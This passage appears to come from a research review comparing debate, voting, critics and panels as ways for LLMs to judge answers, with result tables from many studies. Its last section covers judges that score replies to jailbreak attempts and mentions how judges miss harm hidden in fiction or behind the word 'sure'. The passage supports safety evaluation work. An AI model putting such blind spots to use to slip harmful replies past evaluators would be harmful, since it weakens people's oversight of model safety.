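| Plain prompt | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Vote over nine reasoned verdicts | 74.9 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| Debate, one round | 68.0 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Assess each answer alone, then compare | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
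| Compare one quality at a time | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |

Debate scored almost four points lower than a plain prompt that asked for a verdict with no reasoning. It also scored lower than a vote over nine verdicts, though that vote was no better than the plain prompt. Debate was competitive only on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set where the worse answer is often more attractive and the average judge scores barely above chance.

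The last row of the table shows how much the test set matters. Testing only on MT-Bench would have shown a gain from comparing one quality at a time. That method was the best of all 15 on two of the sets, but it scored 11 points below the plain prompt on the adversarial one.

The choice of model matters about as much. Assessing each answer alone before comparing them had the best average over the 25 models, but ranked seventh when Liu and colleagues paired each method with its best model. With those pairings, two-round debate reached 84.1% and the plain prompt 84.8%, so debate still trailed, but by 0.7 points instead of 3.9. Poor results with small models therefore exaggerate how much debate would harm a good judge.

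Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models gain more from elaborate methods. For each model, they compared the plain prompt with the best of 14 alternatives. The best alternative raised accuracy by 9.4 points for Mistral-7B and by about 3 for the two largest Llama models. The correlation between a model's accuracy with the plain prompt and its best gain was −0.455.

This agrees with the arithmetic of flips, which makes it easier for critique to help a weak judge than a strong one, but the evidence is shaky. Picking the best of 14 results on the test data inflates every gain, and a model that scored low by chance with the plain prompt will seem to improve with almost anything else. Llama-2-7B, for instance, started at 42.5% on LLMBar-Natural, which is worse than guessing, and then showed an apparent gain of 23.5 points.

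Debate went against that pattern, since its deficit was larger for the average model than for the best ones. A likely reason is that small models struggle to follow a long discussion. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which extra agents and longer conversations made it harder for medium-sized models to follow instructions.

### Consistency without human labels

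People often disagree about which answer is better, so *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. Its test suite, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while one model wrote all six in the hard version.

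Sage has two measures. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all the preferences to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever answer comes first. Its IPI is zero because swapping the answers never changes a verdict, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing one preference would fix this, and TOV is 2 because Sage counts the verdict for each order separately.

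| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of three strong models | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Panel of the three | 0.067 | 0.245 |
| Best of three weaker models | 0.133 | 0.415 |
| Panel of the three | 0.116 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 0.129 | 0.386 |
| ChatEval debate, Qwen3-4B | 0.334 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| ChatEval debate, Qwen3-30B | 0.261 | 0.518 |

The panels, whose members did not exchange messages, were slightly more consistent than their best member. The strong panel consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Debate more than doubled Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on the easy questions. Feng and colleagues then tried one round instead of two, a different set of roles, and having the agents respond at the same time, but every version was still worse than no debate.

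The one improvement, for Qwen3-30B on the hard questions, is doubtful. It is measured against an IPI of 0.649 for the model judging alone, but elsewhere the same paper reports that IPI as 0.413. Compared with 0.413, debate made the IPI worse here too. Ten repeated runs of the model varied by only about 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and Feng and colleagues don't comment on it.

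TOV gives nearly the same picture as IPI because each unstable pair needs at least one correction. With 15 pairs, TOV is therefore at least 15 × IPI. For the Qwen3-4B debate on easy questions, that minimum is 5.01, and the measured TOV was 5.105. Almost all of the inconsistency came from verdicts that changed with answer order or between calls, and very little came from circular preferences.

Feng and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy than panels, in which a single judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs. This reduced IPI by 16.1%, compared with 2 to 13% for the panels. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports no reliable benefit from expanding panels of LLM judges from three members to seven.

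A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that calls every pair a tie gets a perfect score on both of Sage's measures. In defence of the measures, Feng and colleagues report that IPI had a correlation of 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, across 13 models. But a correlation across models may not hold when only the pipeline changes. In *ReIFE*, asking the model to resolve its own contradictions between the two orders raised its self-agreement from 46.0 to 86.5, where 100 is perfect, but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Debate had a self-agreement of about 30 in the same paper, and lower accuracy as well, so Sage's result for debate probably reflects a real loss of quality, at least for small open models.

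### Whether debate amplifies bias

Ma and colleagues asked whether debate makes a judge's known biases worse. Their pipeline resembles *DEBATE* more than the strict-lenient debate does, since one judge revises its own verdict after reading a critic, and the prompt encourages the critic to disagree. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from a second set. For each pair they ran the pipeline once normally and once with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict:

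- **Position:** the two answers swap places.
- **Verbosity:** one answer becomes longer without getting better.
- **Bandwagon:** the prompt claims that most people prefer one of the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** the judge first works through the task itself.

The consistency rate is the share of pairs with the same verdict both times. It fell after the first round of debate in every pairing of models and then mostly stayed low. These are the rates for position on MT-Bench:

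| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Position-neutral model | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
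| Llama-3.3-70B | Position-neutral model | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

Ma and colleagues measured instability in verdicts and concluded that debate amplifies bias, but random noise could also cause that instability. If a critic randomly reverses 10% of the judge's verdicts in each run, two runs with the same prompt will disagree on 18% of pairs, even without bias. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted such noise in their swap test of single judges, but Ma and colleagues didn't report that control.

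Judging by their own figures, much of the fall seems to be noise. Consistency dropped about as far in the chain-of-thought test, which favours neither answer, as in the position test. In all nine pairings on MT-Bench, the fall was smallest, or joint smallest, in the bandwagon test, where one would expect social pressure to make the judge do worst.

The last two rows of the table show that the problem isn't inherent in debate. For these, Ma and colleagues used a published method, PINE, to alter the critic's internal workings so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini was a little more consistent than it was alone. A judge's consistency seems to depend on its critic's, so using an unreliable critic is worse than using none.

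Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge, which reads independent verdicts from several models and then picks one or writes its own. On average, its consistency was within about 2% of a single judge's. It became less sensitive to answer position as it read more verdicts. On the second set of pairs, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.793 alone to 0.854 when it wrote its own verdict after reading four other verdicts. Like Sage's panels, the meta-judge keeps the first verdicts independent, and it avoids most of the instability that debate introduces.

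### Re-tests with newer models

Most of the models in these studies were small or already old when the work appeared. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used three stronger ones, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to rate the creativity of 200 short literary texts in Persian. They compared a majority vote with a debate in which the same three models read one another's scores and could revise their own. The models had no opposed roles, so the comparison isolates the exchange fairly well. These are Spearman correlations with the average of five human raters:

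| Quality | Vote | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Elaboration | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Emotion | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Creativity | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Attractiveness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Modarres and colleagues call the differences negligible. Debate is ahead on five of the six qualities, and by 0.03 on average across all six, but they report no significance test, and with 200 texts a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The result is still better for debate than any of the small-model averages, and there is no sign that debate made results worse, as it did with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. Debate also used extra calls for its second stage, so a larger vote might have closed the gap.

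In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these tests. Three copies of it, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debated for two rounds whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Across six test sets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, so these figures combine the effect of debate with the effect of a better model. Ji also tried a reasoning model as the single judge on three of the sets, and it was more accurate than the panel on all three, by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

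Ji's tests within the panel are more useful here because they keep GPT-5.5 fixed. On claims from Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.6% when the agents could read the previous round and 78.8% when they couldn't. This is one of the few results in which reading other agents' arguments clearly seems to help a strong judge, although Ji gives no significance test for it. On scientific claims, changing only the order in which the agents spoke, which shouldn't matter, moved accuracy between 73.2% and 81.2%. The first agent to speak tended to pull the others towards its own leaning.

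Ji's pipeline was also too strict. Ji had a program rewrite the agents' prompts and tested the new versions on 120 claims. The best version instructed the skeptic not to reject valid paraphrases and to give a verdict instead of abstaining when support was missing. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%. All seven newly correct answers had been abstentions, and no right answer was lost (p = 0.016, or about 0.11 after adjusting for the seven versions tried). Accuracy rose by a similar 5 points on a second sample of 120 claims. But 49 of the first 120 claims stayed wrong under every version, and in 40 of those the panel had rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

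One recent test on essays did favour several agents by a small margin. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors most. When both systems saw graded examples, the multi-agent system scored 0.745 and the single agent 0.717. Without examples, they scored 0.592 and 0.566, though the single agent matched the exact human grade slightly more often. Examples raised the single agent's agreement by 0.15, about five times what the extra agents added.

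## Debate, voting and weak judges on questions with known answers

When a critic moves a score away from human ratings, the raters may be wrong rather than the critic. Questions with known answers largely remove that doubt. Two NeurIPS 2025 papers used such questions to test whether agents that exchange arguments do better than agents that just vote. They reached opposite conclusions, and each offers a theorem in support.

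### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, argue for debate. Seven copies of one model, none with a special role, each give a verdict with reasons. They then read one another's responses and judge again, repeating this until they all agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides. The baseline is a majority vote over the seven original verdicts.

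In their model, a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets the task. One of their examples asks which of two answers better explains what a bomb is "while avoiding safety issues". One judge might take this as a request for the safest answer and another as a request for the most complete. After reading the other responses, each judge updates its belief in an interpretation θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x, Z) ∝ P(x | θ) × P(θ) × Πⱼ P(zⱼ | θ)

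Here x is the task, Z is the set of responses, and the last term multiplies together the probability of each response zⱼ if θ is the right interpretation. Hu and colleagues make five main assumptions:

- A judge is most likely to be right under the true interpretation.
- The task itself is most probable under the true interpretation.
- No judge rules out any interpretation in advance.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the judges' responses are independent.
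- At least one of the first responses fits the true interpretation better than any other.

They conclude that this one good response moves the others closer to the truth, so average accuracy rises in every round and the final vote is more accurate than the original one.

The proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the effect of the good response with the combined effect of the bad ones. Suppose there are two interpretations and the judges start with even odds. One of seven responses is four times as likely under the true interpretation, and each of the other six is 1.2 times as likely under the false one. The odds become 4/1.2⁶, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the truth. But if the six are each 1.5 times as likely under the false interpretation, which the assumptions also allow, the odds become 4/1.5⁶, or about 0.35 to 1, and the debate moves the judges away from the truth.

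The proof also assumes that the original vote is about as accurate as the average judge, apart from "minor discrepancies" that supposedly vanish in large groups. But when judges are usually right and err independently, a vote is more accurate than the average judge, and the difference grows with group size.

### Why expected accuracy need not rise

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. After each round of debate, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

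Suppose five identical agents start with these counts:

1. Each is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five answers are right.
2. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the counts become 9 and 6, and the probability is still 9/15 = 0.6.
3. If four agents happen to be right, the probability rises to 10/15 = 0.67. If only two are right, it falls to 8/15 = 0.53.
4. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, it stays at exactly 0.6, and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

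A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the average belief of the agents it reads equals its own. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but not always when each agent reads only some of the others.

Voting, by contrast, turns a small advantage into a larger one. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. In the same model, having the agents exchange answers once before the vote lowers this to 67.5%, because they have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

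The two papers differ on whether a right answer is more persuasive than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues treat every response as adding one to a count, however good its reasons, whereas Hu and colleagues give a response that reflects the true interpretation enough weight to pull the group towards it. Debate can improve expected accuracy only if agents can tell good reasons from bad ones at least some of the time, and neither theorem shows whether they can.

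### Accuracy by task

Hu and colleagues tested four models. The table shows how many points of accuracy debate gained or lost relative to the vote. In the BIG-Bench subset used here, the models judge whether statements about sport are plausible, and in TruthfulQA they pick the one true answer out of three. In the other four sets, they choose the better of two responses, and MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images.

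| Test set | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.1 | −0.5 | not tested | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 0.0 | −0.8 | not tested | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |

Debate won 15 of the 22 comparisons, but its average gain was only 0.3 points. Gemini, the strongest model, gained on all six sets. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper reports no paired tests. A debate that never reaches agreement takes 77 calls, compared with seven for the vote. Hu and colleagues didn't try a larger vote.

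Voting raised Gemini's accuracy on JudgeBench pairs only from 63.7% with one vote to 66.1% with seven. Seven votes would have reached about 78% if their errors were independent, but copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions.

Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven test sets. Averaged over all seven, the vote did best:

| Model | Single agent (%) | Best of nine debate versions (%) | Vote (%) |
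| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Much of the vote's lead comes from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, the same Qwen debate was about one point ahead of the vote, while the best Llama debate was about one point behind. The martingale also fits worst on mathematics. Qwen alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, but its agents averaged only 54.0% in the first round of debate that the paper lists. The first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy substantially, after which it stayed nearly flat, as the theory predicts.

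How researchers extracted the agents' final answers could change whether debate or voting scored higher. On school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with an earlier paper's extraction method. When Choi and colleagues made agents put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

They also changed the debate to favour right answers. Over five rounds with Qwen, ordinary debate averaged about 71%. When agents sometimes copied the previous round's majority, the average rose to 75.8%, still below the vote. When agents kept any answer that was correct, it rose to 82.9%. No real system can do this without knowing the answers, but the result shows how much debate could gain from a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

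### When to stop a debate

Hu and colleagues also propose a rule for ending debates early. After each round, it counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question. It then fits a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts. The fitted curve needs room for two peaks because most debates end in agreement, right or wrong. On most JudgeBench questions, either all seven judges or none were right by the second round.

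The rule then compares the fitted distribution with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Dₜ = max |Fₜ(ψ) − Fₜ₋₁(ψ)|

where Fₜ(ψ) is the estimated share of cases in round t with a correct rate of ψ or less. Debate stops when D stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was never more than about one point below that of the full ten rounds.

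The rule counts correct verdicts, so it can only be used where the answers are known. A developer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a number of rounds, but not to stop a live debate about a new text. A fixed number of rounds may work just as well. With Gemini, accuracy on JudgeBench was 67.6% after three rounds and 67.7% after six with the adaptive rule. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) bases its stopping rule on Abraham Wald's sequential test, a statistical method from the 1940s for collecting evidence only until there is enough to make a decision.

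### Ability and diversity matter more than format

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to see what makes a debate succeed. In each puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. In the standard set-up, three different models each propose a solution, then debate one character at a time, revise their answers and vote.

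Wu and colleagues varied six factors one at a time, with 100 puzzles per set-up: the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, and its difficulty. The models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the team mattered most. Changing the order of discussion or showing confidence helped little.

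The design doesn't fully separate these factors. The fourth agent was the strongest model available, so adding it changed the team's ability as well as its size. GPT-5 also broke ties, so teams that disagree more often would get more help from it.

The debates support part of each theorem. Agents often gave in to the majority instead of correcting it, much as they would if they only counted answers. But valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement, so good arguments had some influence beyond the number of agents giving them.

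### Weak judges with stronger critics

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a critic stronger than the judge, the setting where one would expect debate to help most. A strong model answered a question, and a weaker one decided whether the answer was right. The weak judge represented any supervisor less capable than the system it supervises. The questions were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests can check, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce the exact output grid.

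The judge worked under four conditions:

- **Answer only:** it sees the question and the answer.
- **Consultancy:** the model that wrote the answer, called the proposer, also defends it.
- **Answer and one critique:** a critic, running on the same model as the proposer, says whether it agrees and why.
- **Full debate:** the proposer and the critic also argue with each other.

The critic was free to agree, so it was closer to a second checker than to a devil's advocate. The table shows the gains in macro-F1:

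| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | One critique against answer only | Full debate against consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

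All the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and none of the changes in the last two are. In the three successful pairings, full debate helped mostly by making judges less lenient. With the larger Qwen pair, for example, the share of all verdicts that wrongly accepted an answer fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, while wrong rejections hardly changed.

The critic has to be better than the judge at checking answers. Its ability to solve the problems doesn't predict the gain, since the proposer outperformed the judge in all five pairings. Elasky and colleagues' published error rates show how often each critic, and each judge working from the answer alone, rejected wrong and right answers:

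| Critic / judge | Wrong answers rejected: critic | Wrong answers rejected: judge | Right answers rejected: critic | Right answers rejected: judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 73% | 35% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 64% | 1% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 49% | 60% | 3% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 47% | 60% | 4% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 63% | 68% | 16% | 21% |

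The Opus critic missed more wrong answers than its judge did, but it helped because the judge had been rejecting over a third of the right answers. When the critic could comment, the judge accepted 33 percentage points more of the right answers, a gain that an agent required to always object could not have produced.

In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critique came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who is free to choose the judge could therefore probably use the critic alone and get almost the same result. Elasky and colleagues tested something close to this on the programming problems by giving the judging to the larger Qwen model. They also tried a simpler judge prompt, without instructions to distrust the proposer and build an independent test:

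| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

With the original prompt and the small judge, a critique added 18.5 points. A simpler prompt alone gained 8.5 of those points, and a stronger judge alone gained 14. The critique still added about five points for the stronger judge, which is good evidence that a second look helps even when the same model provides it. This isn't evidence that the critic's role matters, because nobody tested a vote over several verdicts from the stronger judge. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every condition, so it isn't always better.

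Elasky and colleagues ran one test with extra computation, in which two proposers each wrote and defended an answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. So more one-sided advocacy doesn't replace criticism, but the test didn't measure the effect of more independent checking.

One critique also adds fairly few tokens. For the larger Qwen pair, it raised token use by 45% over the answer-only condition, while full debate nearly tripled token use and was no more accurate.

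### What the critics and judges did

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the transcripts and label how agents reached their verdicts. "Verification" meant an agent did its own work, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule again. "Frame inheritance" meant it accepted the proposer's description of the problem and checked the answer against that description. No human checked the labels, so only large differences are reliable.

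One problem asked for a program that builds a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. With a critic, which worked out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3. That total passes the program's check even though the minimum is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

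The judge also needs to do its own checking. In another case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that didn't exist. Among the reviewed cases where this judge reached the correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82% without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. The critique seems to have replaced the judge's own checking.

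On the grid puzzles, critics that wrongly approved an answer had mostly accepted the proposer's interpretation of the puzzle. If the proposer says that the output is four copies of the input, a critic can check every cell against that rule without noticing that the rule contradicts one of the examples. To catch the error, the critic has to derive the rule from the examples itself.

Critics that redo the work can still make mistakes. One Opus critic derived the right rule and the right row of a grid, then misread a 6 in the proposer's answer as a 7 and rejected it. A Qwen critic traced a correct program but left out a step that changed a variable, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

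These cases suggest that an attack agent should solve the problem itself before it reads the proposer's explanation. Its objection should include something the judge can test, such as an input and the output it should produce, and the judge should have to run that test. The agent should also be free to find nothing wrong. Using Gemini, Hu and colleagues tested a design by Liang and colleagues in which agents must take opposing sides and a judge decides. It did worse than a single judge on four of five test sets, including 60.7% against 63.7% on JudgeBench. They suspect this is because the design gives the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge, but they didn't test this explanation.

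### Checking an answer and checking a verdict

The critic in the weak-judge experiments checks an answer before the judge gives a verdict. In many critique pipelines, including the one Ma and colleagues tested, the critic instead checks the verdict.

The mathematics is the same for both uses, since a verdict on a pair with a known winner is also either right or wrong. On average, debate beat the vote by 1.2 points on the four sets where Hu and colleagues had models judge pairs of responses, but lost by 1.2 points on their two sets of ordinary questions. Choi and colleagues had only one judging task, choosing the more helpful or harmless response, and both of their main models scored close to chance on it. Nine of their 18 debate versions beat the vote, so this result provides little evidence either way.

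A critic can object to a verdict much more easily than to an answer. To show that a program is wrong, a critic has to find an input that breaks it, but it can oppose a verdict that A is better than B just by arguing for B, without looking closely at either response. The benefits of checking an answer should therefore carry over best when the critic of a verdict goes back to the text and finds a checkable mistake, such as the unsupported claim about the wiring in the fire summary. They are less likely to carry over to a dispute about whether the summary deserves a 3 or a 4 for style.

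A critic that reads the verdict can adopt the judge's framing as well as the writer's. If the judge's explanation discusses only the town and the date, the critic may check those and miss the wiring. Designers could have the attack agent examine the summary before it sees the draft score, which would bring its task closer to that in the weak-judge experiments. None of these studies compared the two orders.

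Critique also depends on reliable labels, even where answers are supposedly known. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges wrongly accepted 90% of bad answers after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review found at least one problem in each of 646 tasks. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked all three wrong.

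## Critics and defenders in judges of harmful output

Safety testers send a model requests it should refuse and count how often it complies. Many of these requests are jailbreaks, reworked to get past the model's safety training. One test can produce thousands of replies, so testers usually have an LLM judge or a trained classifier decide whether each reply is harmful.

Judging whether a reply is harmful falls between scoring an essay and checking a program. No test can prove harm, but raters usually share a written policy, and the verdict is close to a yes or no. A critic can quote a passage and name the rule it breaks, which is easier to check than a complaint about style. Harm can also be easy to miss when the text around it is polite. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges often err because they rely on surface cues such as the word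 "sure", or because the harmful content is embedded in fiction. A defender could also help by pointing out when a reply sounds willing but contains nothing usable.

However, judges of harmful output don't all apply the same policy. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published judging methods on the same set of replies and found that the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Some methods look for refusals, some score harmfulness and others check replies against a company's usage policy. The human raters counted a reply as harmful only if it fully answered the original request. Accuracy in any such comparison therefore depends partly on whether the judge and the raters use the same definition of harmful, and a critic can't fix a mismatch between definitions.

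### JailJudge

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *ReIFE*, introduced an early multi-agent judge for this task in *JAILJUDGE*. Several judging agents each score the reply from 1 to 10 and give reasons. A program merges the scores and passes on the result with the reasons of the agent whose score is closest to it. Voting agents then act as critics, though they don't have to object. They accept or reject the merged judgment and explain why, and an inference agent gives the final score.

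The program merges the scores with Dempster's rule, which comes from a theory of evidence that allows for uncertainty. It turns a score s into three weights: 0.9 × s/10 for "harmful" (h), 0.9 × (1 − s/10) for "not harmful" (n) and 0.1 for "uncertain" (u). For two judges, the merged weight for "harmful" is

h = (h₁h₂ + h₁u₂ + u₁h₂) / (1 − h₁n₂ − n₁h₂)

The denominator removes combinations in which the judges contradict each other. If two judges both give an 8, each has weights of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1, and the merged score is 8.9. A third 8 raises it to 9.6, whereas an average would stay at 8. The rule treats agreement as additional evidence, which makes sense only if the judges err independently. Copies of one model usually don't, so the merged scores are probably too extreme.

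Liu and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4 and tested it on four sets of replies. These are the F1 scores:

| Judge | JAILJUDGE, mixed requests | JBB Behaviors | JAILJUDGE, ten languages | WildTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 giving reasons | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.563 | 0.644 |
| Merged scores of several agents | 0.832 | 0.958 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| Full system with voting and inference agents | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.679 | 0.676 |

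Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.611 for GPT-4 with reasons on WildTest, but the precision and recall they report give 0.644. The voting and inference agents improved F1 on all four sets, by 0.003 to 0.081. These agents also added model calls, and the researchers didn't test whether adding more judging agents instead would have improved F1 as much.

Improving the prompt helped more than adding agents. On the mixed requests, a GPT-4 judge that gave a verdict without reasons had an F1 of 0.553. Asking for reasons raised this by 0.256, to 0.809, while all the extra agents together added 0.104. A single GPT-4 judge using another research group's prompt scored 0.802 on the same set.

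### The HAJailBench study

A year later, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a judge with a critic and a defender, roles much like those in *CourtEval*. Their aim was to get good verdicts from small, cheap models. It works like this:

1. A program and an LLM check whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the pipeline calls it safe and stops.
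2. The pipeline removes text that the reply has copied from the request, along with meaningless strings.
3. An LLM picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the request, to keep the debate on topic.
4. The critic points out violations and gives a risk level. The defender answers each point and gives its own risk level.
5. They continue for up to three rounds, but stop early if they agree on the risk level or start repeating themselves.
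6. The judge reads the debate and scores the reply from 1 to 10.

A related system, CourtGuard, also gives the debaters written policies to cite.

To test the pipeline, Lin and colleagues built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled replies. The replies come from many models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and from attempts at 100 harmful goals. Annotators scored only the reply, not the request, by how much it would help somebody do harm. One person and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, first scored each reply. If the highest and lowest of these three scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the reply without seeing the models' scores.

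This saves work but may favour GPT-4o in the results. A second reviewer could catch a human mistake that GPT-4o disagreed with, while a mistake that both models shared would stay in the labels. *JAILJUDGE* has a similar weakness, because people rechecked only the labels that differed from GPT-4's.

The study measures human agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that people and a judge each call 30 of 100 replies harmful and that they agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so κ is 0.32/0.42 = 0.76.

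GPT-4o achieved about the same on HAJailBench with a single call, with a kappa of 0.759. The critic-and-defender pipeline reached 0.733 with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, at an estimated 46% of GPT-4o's cost. In the example with 100 replies, this difference would be about one verdict. JailJudge on the same Qwen model reached only 0.555 and cost slightly more. In the first version of the paper, which covered 12,000 replies, the pipeline also beat JailJudge on three smaller Qwen models, by 0.09 to 0.13.

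The pipeline also outperformed JailJudge on JailJudge's own test set, with a kappa of 0.684 against 0.601, and cost 8% more. This is a useful check because Lin and colleagues didn't build that set.

The pipeline costs less than GPT-4o but is slightly less accurate. The saving is based on mid-2025 prices and a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a newer single model might now be both cheaper and better. Lin and colleagues did not report results for the pipeline with GPT-4o in every role, so the study doesn't show whether critique improves a strong judge.

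### Rounds, roles and computation

The ablations, all on Qwen3-14B, vary the length of the debate and the steps before it:

| Version | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, without steps 1 to 5 | 0.520 | $0.60 |
| No debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
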